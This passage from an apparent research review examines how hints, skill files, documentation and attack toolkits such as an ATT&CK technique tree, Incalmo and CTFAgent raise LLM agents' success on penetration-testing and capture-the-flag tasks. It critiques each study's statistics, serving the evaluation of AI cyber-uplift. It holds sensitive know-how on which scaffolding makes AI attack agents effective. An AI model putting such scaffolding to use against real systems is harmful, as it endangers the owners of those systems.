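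### Hints after failure

Bakker and Hastings (2025), in *Autonomous Penetration Testing*, connected GPT-4o to Bandit, an online security game for beginners. Their simple harness worked with 25 of the game's 33 levels, and GPT-4o solved 18 of those 25 (72%) unaided. They gave hints only on the levels where it had got stuck, and these raised the total to 20 (80%).

Neither of the successful hints named a tool. Both levels involved a folder of configuration files for scheduled tasks, and the hint gave a number in the right file's name. A human player could have worked out the number from the level they were on, but the harness hadn't given GPT-4o its current level. The hints made up for missing information about the game, and GPT-4o needed no extra security knowledge to use them.

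The levels GPT-4o failed tell us more about the effect of naming tools. On one of them, Bakker and Hastings found that the model ran nmap, a standard network scanner, but could not interpret the results and kept trying to connect to the wrong server. GPT-4o was already using the right program, so naming nmap in the prompt would not have helped. On two other levels, the model stayed stuck whatever help the researchers added.

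The harness caused some of the trouble because it ran every command in a new session, so the model could not stay in a folder after switching to it. On one level, GPT-4o seemed to have the steps right but kept losing track of which folder it was supposed to be working in.

### General advice and case-specific strategy

An experiment outside security comes closest to separating a method's name from knowledge of how to use it. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on interactive proofs, in which an agent exchanges messages with a checking program to show that a claim is true.

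In one type of problem, the claim is that two networks of points and lines have different structures. The checker secretly picks one of the networks, shuffles the labels on its points and asks the agent which network it was. An agent that can tell the structures apart will always be right. If the structures were the same, the agent could only guess, and the checker would catch it over many rounds.

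Shu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Terra ten minutes for each of 40 cases and varied the advice in the prompt.

| Advice | What it added | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 9 |
| General directions | A method for that family of problems | 9 |
| Engineering advice | Reminders to save replies, check messages and leave time to finish | 14 |
| Expert strategy | The general directions, how the researchers built the case and a strategy for it | 22 |

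Some cases ask for a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The general directions recommend looking for a recognisable structure before trying a generic search. For one such case, the expert prompt adds that the network is a wheel, a ring of points each connected to a central hub, and suggests going around the ring with one detour through the hub.

General directions changed how the model failed but did not increase the number of passes. The model lacked an adequate method in 18 cases, down from 24, and failed despite having broadly the right approach in 13, up from 7. Engineering advice reduced mistakes in carrying out the procedure from 45% of runs to 37.5%. Shu and colleagues did not test general directions and engineering advice together, though the combination might have turned some of the 13 failures into passes.

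Without advice, the model passed an average of 9.3 cases over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.6, so chance is unlikely to explain 14 or 22 passes. The comparison with the baseline is slightly confounded because all three kinds of advice came with extra rules about computing resources. These rules don't confound the comparison between general directions and the expert strategy, since both prompts included them.

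That comparison is also the reason to keep general and case-specific advice apart. The expert prompt included the general directions, which had added nothing by themselves, so the other 13 passes depended on the information about the case. Someone who saw only the 9 and the 22 might wrongly conclude that telling a model the right method more than doubles its success.

Low-skill users are also much less likely to have case-specific information. They might find a general method in a textbook or get it from the model. But writing the expert prompts of Shu and colleagues required knowing how the researchers built each case, which even a real expert would normally have to work out. The equivalent in security would be telling the agent which flaw was planted in the target. A test that provides this information measures how well the agent acts on a diagnosis, but not whether it can make one.

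By this standard, the hints in the misuse and security experiments were all case-specific. AgentHarm's hints named the first tool for each task, the write-ups explained how to solve the challenge the agent was attempting, and the Bandit hints pointed to a particular file. None of these experiments gave agents a general list of standard security tools, the help a low-skill user could most easily find.

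The result for general directions may not apply to such a list. In the proof experiment, the model usually had to turn the suggested method into working code. A standard security program already contains the code, so naming one could save the agent more work if the program is installed and the agent can interpret its output.

### Scoring replies that name tools

These experiments score what an agent does. When a chatbot only gives advice, the user has to do the work, so a grader has to judge how much the advice would help.

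If a chatbot recommends a search engine and an email program to someone who asks what to do about a lost passport, the reply scores zero on AgentHarm's checks because the model called no tools. The benchmark's refusal judge still would not count the reply as a refusal, because Andriushchenko and colleagues instructed it to look for responses that consist only of a refusal. Neither measure shows whether the person could now report the passport lost.

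Andriushchenko and colleagues also rewrote some of their tasks as chat questions and compared the refusal rates. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests and 50% of the matching agent tasks. These rates measure how willing the model was to answer, but not how useful its answers were, because a reply that names one program and a reply with complete instructions both count as non-refusals.

A grader could apply the same two checks to written advice, asking whether the email the traveller could then send would reach the right office and contain the right details. The recommendation of a search engine and an email program fails both checks, because the traveller still has to recognise the official website and find out what the office needs to know. A reply that explained how to do both could pass.

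The checks on tool use don't transfer as well. A grader who looked for the words "search engine" and "email" would give the unhelpful reply full marks and give none to a reply with the office's correct phone number, which might be all the traveller needs.

Even with better checks, a grader who reads only the reply has to guess what the user could do with it. A security professional who had forgotten a scanner's name might need only the name, while a novice might install the scanner and then be unable to interpret the results, as GPT-4o was on Bandit.

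## Experiments that add written procedures

Written procedures raise agents' success rates on many kinds of professional tasks. It is less clear whether they help an agent attack computer systems, because the most direct experiment was too small to detect a moderate effect. Like hints in a prompt, these procedures are text given to the agent, but they can be thousands of words long.

### What a skill file contains

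A skill is a folder with one required file, which gives the skill's name, a one-line description and then the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates, worked examples and reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 47,150 different public skills, most of them short.

Zhang and Long (2026) explain in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* that the harness first shows the model only each skill's name and description, and the agent opens the full instructions if a description looks relevant. This saves space, but an agent may never open the skill it needs. With Google's own harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened a task's skills in 90% of runs, and skills added 24.8 points to its success rate. With another harness, OpenHands, it opened them in only 54% of runs, and skills added 19.0 points. These gains measure the effect of offering a skill, which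 may be smaller than the effect of reading it.

A skill can supply several levels of help at once, from a program's name to a working script. Li and colleagues exclude documentation that only describes a tool, so a list of security programs would not count as a skill. Their experiments compare agents given the whole skill with agents given none of it.

### SkillsBench's two editions

Each SkillsBench task has a written instruction, an isolated computer environment, a reference solution and an automatic test. Agents attempt each task with and without the skills folder, and the instruction never mentions the skills. Skills must not contain expected answers, task-specific file names or the exact commands that solve the task.

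The benchmark has changed since it first appeared in February 2026.

| | February 2026 edition | Later edition |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 84 | 87 |
| Combinations of model and harness | 7 | 18 |
| Average success without skills | 24.3% | 33.9% |
| Average success with skills | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| Reported gain | 16.2 points | 16.6 points |
| Cybersecurity, without and with skills | 20.8% and 44.0% | 29.5% and 48.4% |
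| Tasks with lower success with skills | 16 | 13 |

The average gain barely changed although the later edition used newer models. The tasks and harnesses also changed, so this doesn't show that skills help newer models as much as older ones.

Both averages come from favourable conditions. In the early edition, reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance, and the skills came from the top quarter for quality. The benchmark's skills averaged 10.1 on a 12-point quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills. A user who downloaded a typical skill for a typical task would probably gain less than 16 points. The early edition also had no comparison with irrelevant text of the same length, so the procedures may not account for the whole gain.

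In the later edition, the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, improved least even though it had the most room to improve. Its score rose from 16.0% to 20.1%, and it opened the skills in fewer than half of its runs. GLM 5.1, a model of middling ability on these tasks, gained the most, at 25.7 points. The best performer, GPT-5.5 with OpenHands, gained 15.8 points. Using a skill evidently takes some ability, as did adapting past solutions in the CTF-Dojo experiment.

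Tasks with longer documentation improved less. In the later edition, the five tasks with the longest skills improved by 0.7 points on average, while the 22 with the shortest improved by 19.0. But this compares different tasks, and their authors may have written more where the work was harder to explain.

### Seven cybersecurity tasks

The later edition's cybersecurity gain, from 29.5% to 48.4%, is based on seven tasks. Agents had to analyse recorded network traffic, repair two known vulnerabilities, check software packages for flaws, write a rule to detect stolen data leaving a network, and set up two kinds of automated bug-finding. These are all defensive or maintenance tasks, and none requires breaking into anything, though some of the skills involved would help an attacker.

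Two tasks produced the whole net gain. Success at traffic analysis rose from 0% to 81.5%, and success at checking software packages rose from 1.9% to 61.1%, a combined gain of 141 percentage points. The average gain across all seven tasks was 18.9 points, or 132 in total, so success on the other five must have fallen slightly on average.

Li and colleagues say the traffic-analysis skill succeeded partly because it named the standard data source and warned of a quirk in how to read it. The skill gave both the name and the warning, so the result can't show whether the name alone would have been enough.

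Success fell by 7.4 percentage points on the task of writing a detection rule and by 3.7 on one of the repair tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that these skills steered agents towards software they couldn't debug. Naming a program could have the same effect. However, each task had 54 runs with skills and 54 without, so the falls amount to four runs and two runs.

### Skills that models write for themselves

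If a model could write good procedures for itself, a low-skill user would not need an expert to supply them. Li and colleagues tested whether models can do this by asking them to write one to five skills before attempting each task. This lowered average success by 1.3 points in the early edition.

The models often identified what kind of knowledge a task required but wrote vague instructions. For example, one recommended pandas, a standard data-analysis library, without specifying which functions to call. The model had already named the tool, so a user who supplied the name would have added nothing. This example comes from data analysis, and models may be less able to name security tools.

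The later edition repeated the test with three combinations of model and harness. Success fell by 8.1 to 11.5 points with self-written skills and rose by 18.2 to 24.8 with the benchmark's own. It would be easy to conclude that models don't know the procedures, but the run records suggest other causes:

- In 10 of 12 runs that the researchers examined with the Codex and Gemini harnesses, the agent never opened the skills. An unopened file can't explain a fall of 11 points, so part of that fall remains unexplained.
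- With the Claude Code harness, the same attempt had to cover both writing the skills and doing the task. In one case, the model used up the attempt on the writing, even though it had already produced a correct solution.
- When agents did use their own skills, they could repeat a mistake without checking it. One self-written skill gave the wrong unit of measurement, which made a calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept that reading of the data.)

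The clearest success for a self-written skill was also weak evidence, because the model wrote the skill inside the grading environment and listed the exact items the test would check.

### Grading rules, placeholders and extra skills

In November 2026, Zhang and Long published an audit of SkillsBench. They read the source code of the tasks, tests and skills, and reanalysed 7,554 public runs. The average gain was 18.7 points in their sample, which differs from the one behind the later edition's headline figures.

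On three tasks, the skill contained a requirement that the test enforced but the instruction left out. One instruction was to put formulas in a spreadsheet. The test read only the stored results of those formulas, which some software doesn't save, and the skill included a reminder to recalculate before saving. Zhang and Long made two copies of a workbook with identical formulas, one with stored results and one without. The copy with stored results passed all six checks, and the other passed three.

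On these three tasks, average success rose from 5.0% to 79.6% with skills. Leaving the tasks out lowers the benchmark's average gain from 18.7 to 16.1 points. This probably overcorrects, because the skills also contained genuine guidance and the auditors didn't rerun the agents with complete instructions.

One of the three tasks asks which river stations are at risk of flooding. Li and colleagues credit the improvement on this task to a skill that specified the standard statistical method, including the functions to call. Zhang and Long point out that the instruction never defined a flood, while the skill gave an official definition. A single skill file can thus supply both the name of a method and an undisclosed grading rule. The tasks Zhang and Long recommend auditing next include traffic analysis, which produced the largest cybersecurity gain.

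The audit also found that four tasks had leftover skill folders named after jobs, such as "senior data engineer", and that some of the files inside were unfinished placeholders. Zhang and Long found no evidence that these folders lowered success, perhaps because agents don't have to open irrelevant skills.

Extra skills in the OpenHands harness are a bigger problem for the comparison. Maintainers examined the opening prompts of 190 OpenHands runs. In 155 of the 184 runs with skills, the prompt also listed 48 skills built into the harness. The same 48 were listed in four of the six runs that should have had no skills. Differences between harnesses may therefore reflect the skills each one included by default.

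### Do skills make some tasks harder?

Li and colleagues reported lower success with skills than without them on 16 tasks in the early edition and 13 in the later one. They suggest that a skill can replace a simple method with a complicated one, or displace a strategy that the model already uses well.

Many of these drops could be due to chance, because each combination of model and harness usually attempted a task only three times per condition. Over three attempts in each condition, a model that succeeds 70% of the time with or without a skill will do worse with the skill about one time in three.

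Zhang and Long shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Of the 83 tasks they could analyse, 26 showed a statistically significant gain and none showed a significant loss. On one task, scores were 38.1 points higher with the skill in the first batch of runs and 28.2 points lower with it in the second, although the skill files were identical.

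This doesn't establish that skills are harmless. The auditors estimate that a design with three runs per condition has an 80% chance of detecting harm only if a skill lowers success on a task by about 24 points or more. They also selected the cases where a skill seemed to do harm and checked them against runs they had held back. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8). Some of the harm may be real, though a technical fault that affected several runs in one condition could produce the same pattern.

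### More documentation for a hacking agent

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko et al., 2026) tested written procedures on offensive security tasks. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 15 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in memory corruption, reverse engineering, web security and cryptography. It tried each challenge three times with each of four amounts of documentation, for 180 runs of up to an hour each. An operator typed "Continue" about every ten minutes but gave no hints.

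The model and its main tools stayed the same. The agent reached the tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. Each tool came with a schema, a formal list of its functions and the inputs they accept. If the model entered a word where a function needed a number, the software rejected the call and returned an error.

| Documentation | Lines | What the agent received | Solved, of 45 | Success |
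|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55 | Tool definitions and schemas | 35 | 77.8% |
| Lessons | 1,478 | The same, with lessons from earlier sessions and an automatic classifier of challenges | 37 | 82.2% |
| Templates | 1,976 | The tool definitions and classifier, with an ordered workflow and attack templates for each type of flaw | 38 | 84.4% |
| Full | 4,147 | All of the above, with guides to the documents | 39 | 86.7% |

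(Hugglestone and colleagues call the full set "Baseline" because it was the system's original configuration, but the minimal set was the control.)

The minimal condition already listed the tools, which were installed and working. The experiment therefore measures how much lessons, workflows and procedures help an agent that already has the tools and their names, not how much naming the tools helps. The three fuller conditions also included the classifier, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the added text.

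*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same runs as a test of skills. The two papers share several authors and all their data, so the second is not a replication. The gain from minimal to full documentation was 8.9 points (95% interval −6.8 to +24.6). A separate test in the original paper, which allowed for similar results among runs on the same challenge, also found no significant difference between the four conditions (p = 0.29).

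The agent received all the documents at the start, whereas with skill files it would have opened only the relevant ones. The full condition therefore put about 36,000 tokens into the model's context. The operator noted that the agent sometimes "forgets things and ignores instructions" with the full set, a problem that real skill files might avoid.

### Where the extra solutions came from

The agent solved nine of the 15 challenges on every attempt, whatever documentation it had. The other six account for all the differences.

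| Challenge | Minimal | Lessons | Templates | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption, first | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Memory corruption, second | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Web, first | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Web, second | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Cryptography | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
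| Total | 8 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

On these six, success rose from 44.4% to 66.7%. The difference is still not statistically significant, and three of the four extra solutions came from one memory-corruption challenge.

The reverse-engineering challenge is the most informative about the effect of naming a method. To solve it, the agent had to recover a PIN from small differences in how long a program took to run. Without the attack templates, the agent tried symbolic execution, which calculates the inputs that lead a program to a given result but doesn't measure time. The templates pointed to timing attacks, and the agent solved the challenge only in the two conditions that included them. A single line naming timing attacks might have been enough, but the researchers didn't test that.

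By contrast, the agent solved one tutorial challenge within three minutes in every condition. The tool schema listed a function that did almost exactly what the challenge required, so the function's name and description already suggested the solution.

Successful runs took 8.7 minutes on average with minimal documentation and 10.5 minutes with full documentation. Reading more may have slowed the agent down, but the average for full documentation also includes successful runs on challenges that the agent never solved with minimal documentation.

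### How many runs would be enough

Suppose full documentation really does raise success from 77.8% to 86.7%. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of runs, n, that each condition needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.778 × 0.222 + 0.867 × 0.133) ÷ 0.089² ≈ 285

In the first bracket, 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much results vary by chance in the two conditions, and 0.089 is the difference to detect.

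The experiment had 45 runs per condition. By the same formula, it had about a 20% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.9 points. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if full documentation had raised the success rate to about 97%.

The formula assumes independent runs, but runs on the same challenge tend to have the same result. Making 19 attempts at each of these 15 challenges would reach 285 runs without revealing much about other challenges. Three attempts at each of 95 different challenges would be more informative.

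Harder challenges would also help. If success on them rose from 44.4% to 66.7%, as it did on the six above, about 75 runs per condition would be enough. But those six stand out because their results varied, so a new set of hard challenges might well show a smaller gain.

Chacko and colleagues' claim that the benefit of skills collapsed in this domain is stronger than the interval supports. The interval excludes the gains of more than 40 points that SkillsBench's early edition reported in healthcare and manufacturing, but it includes that edition's overall average gain of 16.2 points. It also includes the cybersecurity gains from both editions, 23.2 and 18.9 points, although those came from defensive tasks.

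### Feedback as a substitute for procedures

To explain the small gain, Chacko and colleagues propose that skills help less when the agent's tools already give it good feedback. They define good feedback as consistent (the same action always gets the same response), structured and fast. Examples are a network scanner that returns an ordered list of open ports and a challenge that accepts or rejects a flag within seconds. An agent that can see at once what went wrong may not need written instructions to correct it. They argue that feedback is often weak, late or missing in healthcare, where skills helped most in the early SkillsBench.

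They derive three predictions. Skills should become more useful if researchers replace the structured results with raw command-line text. Skills should help less on tasks with frequent, immediate checks than on tasks with rare or delayed ones. And skills should do harm when they contradict the feedback, but help when they supply something the environment can't reveal, such as a professional convention.

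The timing challenge fits the third prediction, because an error message from a symbolic-execution tool would not lead someone to measure time instead. SkillsBench's flood and spreadsheet tasks also fit, since an agent could not discover the missing rule by trial and error. However, these examples were chosen after the results were known, and the SkillsBench ones partly reflect incomplete instructions.

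Chacko and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that the challenges were too easy. Success in the minimal condition was already 77.8%, so documentation could have added at most 22.2 percentage points. Some of the challenges also came from public collections, so they may have been in the model's training data. The larger gain on the six challenges with room to improve is consistent with this explanation, but the sample is too small to confirm it.

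The experiment never varied the feedback, so it can't test the hypothesis directly. It is also unclear how much structured feedback the agent used, because it had a general command tool with few restrictions as well as the tools with strict schemas, and Hugglestone and colleagues kept no record of individual calls. Some calls also hung until the time ran out, and these counted as failures regardless of the documentation.

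Chacko and colleagues propose an experiment that varies both the feedback and the skills on a larger, harder set of tasks. If feedback replaces procedures, skills should add little when the feedback is structured, even on hard tasks, and more when the agent sees only raw text. If the original challenges were too easy, skills should help on hard tasks with either kind of feedback. Hugglestone and colleagues propose a similar comparison of structured tools with a raw command line, with the same programs installed in both conditions.

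If the feedback hypothesis is correct, a low-skill user might manage without written procedures, but an expert would still have to choose the tools, connect them to the model and define their schemas beforehand.

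## Experiments that build a framework or toolkit into the agent

Some developers build a security framework into the software that runs the agent. The software limits which steps the model can choose, or carries out the steps itself, so the user needs very little security vocabulary. With this kind of help, some agents have gone from failing almost completely to succeeding on most targets. In each case the developers added much more than a framework's name.

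### A fixed tree of ATT&CK techniques

In *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025) built an agent for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The agent follows a fixed tree of 30 ATT&CK techniques. For each technique, the tree stores ATT&CK's description, a status (to do, in progress, completed or failed), any findings so far and the techniques that may come next.

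A human tester enters the target's address, and the agent then repeats a loop:

1. The model writes commands for the technique in progress.
2. The tester runs them and returns the output.
3. The model summarises the output and recommends whether to mark the technique as completed. The agent or the tester updates the tree.
4. If the technique is still in progress, the model writes new commands. After five invalid commands, the technique counts as failed.
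5. After completing a technique, the model chooses the next one from the permitted list. After a failure, it returns to the previous list and chooses something else.

Nakano and colleagues compared this agent with PentestGPT, an open-source program that Deng and colleagues published in 2024. PentestGPT also uses a task tree, but the model writes the tree and keeps revising it. The two agents request commands in nearly the same words, and their prompts average 324 and 321 tokens, so prompt length can't explain a difference in results.

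The test used ten practice machines from the training platform Hack The Box, with 103 subtasks in total.

| Model | Subtasks completed, PentestGPT | Subtasks completed, ATT&CK tree | Machines finished, PentestGPT | Machines finished, ATT&CK tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.5% | 71.8% | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% | 5 | 5 |

GPT-4 gained three subtasks, two on one machine and one on another, and did equally well with both agents on the other eight machines. The paper gives one result per machine, so a gain of three subtasks could easily be due to chance.

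The tree did reduce the number of queries GPT-4 needed, from 1,334 with PentestGPT to 530 in total across the machines. Nakano and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to the new agent updating its tree in ordinary code, whereas PentestGPT repeatedly prompts the model to rewrite the tree.

### Why the weaker models did so badly with PentestGPT

The gains of nearly 60 points for Llama and Gemini depend on very low baselines. Nakano and colleagues ended an attempt when the model gave three repetitive or unhelpful replies in a row. On at least five of the ten machines, Llama with PentestGPT completed no further subtasks after its sixth query.

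On one machine, Gemini received valid results from the scanner nmap but kept generating instructions for the tester to run the same scan. It already had the tool's name but had no record of what it had done. The fixed tree supplies that record.

Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) saw a similar problem when they independently tested PentestGPT in *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*. By the time GPT-4o had obtained a password for a remote login service, it had lost track of the service. They suspect this happens because each part of PentestGPT receives only the last five exchanges.

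A skilled tester could have broken Gemini's loop by pointing out that the scan was finished, but a novice might have run the scan again. The low baseline may therefore be realistic for a novice, though it is a poor measure of how much Llama and Gemini know about security.

The human's contribution is hard to measure in either agent. Nakano and colleagues' tester ran every command and could mark techniques as completed. In a demonstration of PentestGPT that Isozaki and colleagues examined, the program's developer worked out without its help that a firewall was blocking a tool. He also picked the most useful output to pass to the model.

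Isozaki and colleagues set stricter rules for the human helper, including a limit of five attempts on most steps. They used 13 machines with 152 tasks, and whenever the model failed a task they supplied the answer so that it could attempt the rest. GPT-4o succeeded on 34% of the tasks and Llama 3.1-405B, a much larger model than Llama-3-8B, on 43%. Neither gained full control of any machine without failing a task. These rates are far below GPT-4's 75.7% in the other study, but the machines were different, so the stricter rules may not be the reason.

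### ATT&CK's names and the tree's order

This tree gives a model much more help than an instruction to "follow MITRE ATT&CK" would. ATT&CK is a catalogue, and Nakano and colleagues had to turn it into a sequence. They took the order from another research framework and the permitted next steps from the related techniques mentioned on ATT&CK's pages. They also removed techniques that didn't suit the exercise, such as phishing and attacks on cloud services.

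They suggest that ATT&CK's vocabulary helps a model connect what it knows to the task. That is plausible, but they didn't test the vocabulary separately from the order or from the record of progress. Three further versions of the agent would separate them:

| Version | ATT&CK names and descriptions | Fixed lists of next steps | Progress recorded in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | No | No | No |
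| Names only | Yes | No | No |
| Record only | No | No | Yes |
| Order with plain labels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full ATT&CK tree | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the "names only" version did no better than PentestGPT, the vocabulary would add little by itself. Gemini's repeated scans suggest that the record alone might produce much of the gain.

The tree couldn't supply everything the agent needed on the two hard machines. With the tree, all three models stopped after 4 of 8 subtasks on one machine and 3 of 13 on the other, and GPT-4 got just as far with PentestGPT. One machine required exploiting an obscure flaw in a login system. The other required advanced features of Burp Suite, a program for testing websites. The agent could already do basic tasks of that kind, so it needed more skill with the program, which naming the program in the prompt would not have provided.

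### Incalmo turns plans into actions

With the ATT&CK tree, the model still has to write correct commands. Incalmo, a toolkit from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025), removes that requirement. The model plans an attack using five high-level tasks: scanning a network, searching a computer for information, moving to another computer, gaining higher privileges and copying data out. Ordinary code selects and runs a suitable program for each task. The toolkit also keeps a record of the network and can suggest routes to a target.

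In the first study, six models attacked ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. According to Anthropic, models with the Incalmo toolkit fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four. Without it, no model completed an attack, and the only partial success was when Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied out a single file. The prompts covered only the toolkit, the scenario and the goal.

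These results are a poor guide to real attacks because the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind and the networks had no active defences.

A later edition of the study tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 networks, with five attempts at each. The model succeeded on 37 networks with Incalmo and on three with the best of the earlier agents. A network counted as a success if the model obtained just one important asset, such as a database, in any of the five attempts. With Incalmo, the model succeeded on all five attempts in 28 networks, and it obtained every important asset over the five attempts combined in nine.

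The earlier agent ran on Kali Linux, which comes with standard security programs, and the researchers wrote its prompt with a specialist at a leading AI developer. These tools and expert instructions were not enough on most of these networks. Singer and colleagues studied the agent's logs on a smaller set of networks and found that 47% to 90% of its actions were irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. Even when it chose a relevant task, it often got the commands wrong.

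In the logs, PentestGPT found a web server and advised the user to look for vulnerabilities, but didn't suggest how. Naming a suitable scanner might have prevented this failure, since it would at least have given the user somewhere to start. Naming a tool would not have prevented Claude Sonnet 4's failure with the expert prompt, because the model correctly identified the flaw to exploit but wrote faulty code for it.

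### Removing parts of the toolkit

Singer and colleagues then changed one part of Incalmo at a time. Most of these tests used ten networks and ten planning models, but the last one in the table used three networks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Version of Incalmo | Networks with at least one asset obtained |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6 to 9 of 10, depending on the model |
| Model can't consult the network record or suggested routes | 1 to 5 fewer |
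| 19 small actions in place of the five high-level tasks | 0 of 10 with every model |
| Language models carry out all five tasks | 0 of 3 |

The version with 19 small actions shows that working tools can be useless to a model that can't combine them. The actions had descriptive names and mirrored the code inside the high-level tasks. They included reading a file and exploiting a particular known flaw. The model could also still consult the network record, but it failed in every case.

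This result may exaggerate the value of the high-level tasks, though, because the model could use only the 19 listed actions, and some of the failures could have come from that restriction. With an ordinary command line and the expert prompt, models obtained something on two of the same ten networks.

In the final test, language models replaced the ordinary code that carried out the tasks, with a limit of ten interactions per task. The agent failed completely when they replaced all five sets of code, but still succeeded on all three networks when they replaced only the code for moving between computers.

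Incalmo worked with quite weak models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Singer and colleagues conclude that the toolkit's design mattered more than the model's size. If so, a simple script might be able to run the same toolkit, since the part that suggests routes can already recommend next steps by itself. Caldera, an automated attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, failed on the ten networks and frequently attacked its own computer. But it lacks Incalmo's task code, so its failure doesn't show how a script would do with that code.

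If a script could match the models, most of the gain would come from the toolkit, so a fair estimate of uplift from AI would need a baseline that includes the toolkit without AI.

### Newer models on the same networks

Anthropic compared two generations of its models on an Incalmo network that imitates the 2017 data breach at the credit-reporting company Equifax. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with only a command line on Kali Linux, searched its own computer, judged the environment too restricted and stopped. With Incalmo, the same model copied data from all 48 databases.

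Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five attempts without the Incalmo toolkit. It recognised the vulnerable software, recalled the flaw and wrote working code to exploit it, without being told which weakness to look for. Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model did not look the flaw up. But the flaw is famous and well documented, so this is an easy test of whether a model can name the right flaw without help. Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress without the toolkit on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested.

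Models have improved considerably since then. CyberScoop reports that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and a previously unsolved attack in three of ten. Those networks were also small and undefended, but they differ from Incalmo's, so the results don't show how many of the five remaining networks a 2026 model could handle without the toolkit.

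A comparison may overstate a toolkit's value if the agent without the toolkit gets too little computing power. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 got further when they could use more computing power during the attack, and the researchers did not see the gains level off.

### Retrieved knowledge and a better environment

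Capture-the-flag challenges are much smaller than these networks, so it is easier to remove one kind of help at a time. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) first tested models' security knowledge. The models did well on multiple-choice questions, where the right technique was among the options, but poorly when they had to come up with a technique for a given situation.

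This suggests that naming a suitable technique could help a model that can't recall it but can still recognise it. The same could be true of tools, although a list of common security programs would be much longer than the handful of options in a multiple-choice question.

Ji and colleagues then built an agent, CTFAgent, that gives the model two kinds of help. The first is a database of technical knowledge extracted from past write-ups. The software retrieves notes on similar flaws when the model reads a challenge's code, and notes on how to carry out an attack when the model proposes one. The second is a better working environment, with live connections to remote servers, a stronger program for turning compiled software back into readable code, and reminders about using the tools.

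The researchers tested CTFAgent with GPT-4-Turbo on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 high-school-level challenges, and on a harder set of 200 from a New York University (NYU) competition. They compared it with the agents that came with each set.

| Version | InterCode: found a valid approach (of 100) | InterCode: solved (of 100) | NYU: solved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CTFAgent | 82 | 73 | 18 |
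| Without retrieved knowledge | 76 | 59 | 13 |
| Without the better environment | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| Baseline agent | 48 | 39 | 8 |

On InterCode, the agent solved 14 fewer challenges without the knowledge and 12 fewer without the environment. These losses are uncertain because each version tried each challenge only once. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 27 points for the knowledge and −1 to 25 for the environment.

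The better environment seems to have helped the model mostly with finding flaws, perhaps because the code was easier to read, while the retrieved knowledge helped with exploiting them. Ji and colleagues say instead that the environment mainly helped with exploitation. But without it, the model found a valid approach in 13 fewer challenges and still solved 88% of those where it found one, almost the same as the complete agent's 89%. Without the retrieved knowledge, that share fell to 78%.

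Neither ablation isolates the effect of naming a tool or technique. A retrieved note can also explain the flaw and give an example of how to exploit it, and the environment combines better programs with advice on when to use them. On web challenges, CTFAgent did worse than human teams with the same total score. Ji and colleagues attribute this partly to its inability to operate graphical programs such as Burp Suite, which naming those programs would not fix.

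### A simpler agent with a higher score

An agent may not need special tools to do well on InterCode. EnIGMA (Abramovich et al., 2024), an agent with special tools for working with interactive programs, solved 72 of the 100 challenges. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov et al., 2024) describes a later agent from Palisade Research that solved 81 of 85 (95%) without such tools. It used an ordinary command line, was prompted to reason before each action and had one added planning step. GPT-4o chose the actions, and a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote the plan.

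Part of the gap between 72% and 95% comes from how the challenges were counted. Turtayev and colleagues left out 15 challenges, most of which depended on websites no longer available. If EnIGMA solved none of those 15, its score on the other 85 would be 85%. They also gave their agent five attempts at each challenge. In an early version of their agent, allowing ten attempts instead of one raised GPT-4o's total from 26 to 43.

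The agent had a simple design and many tools. The researchers installed security programs and code libraries that the model had tried to use, so in many cases the model had named the tools itself and needed only the software. Removing the extra packages reduced the total from 81 to 78, and other changes had larger effects.

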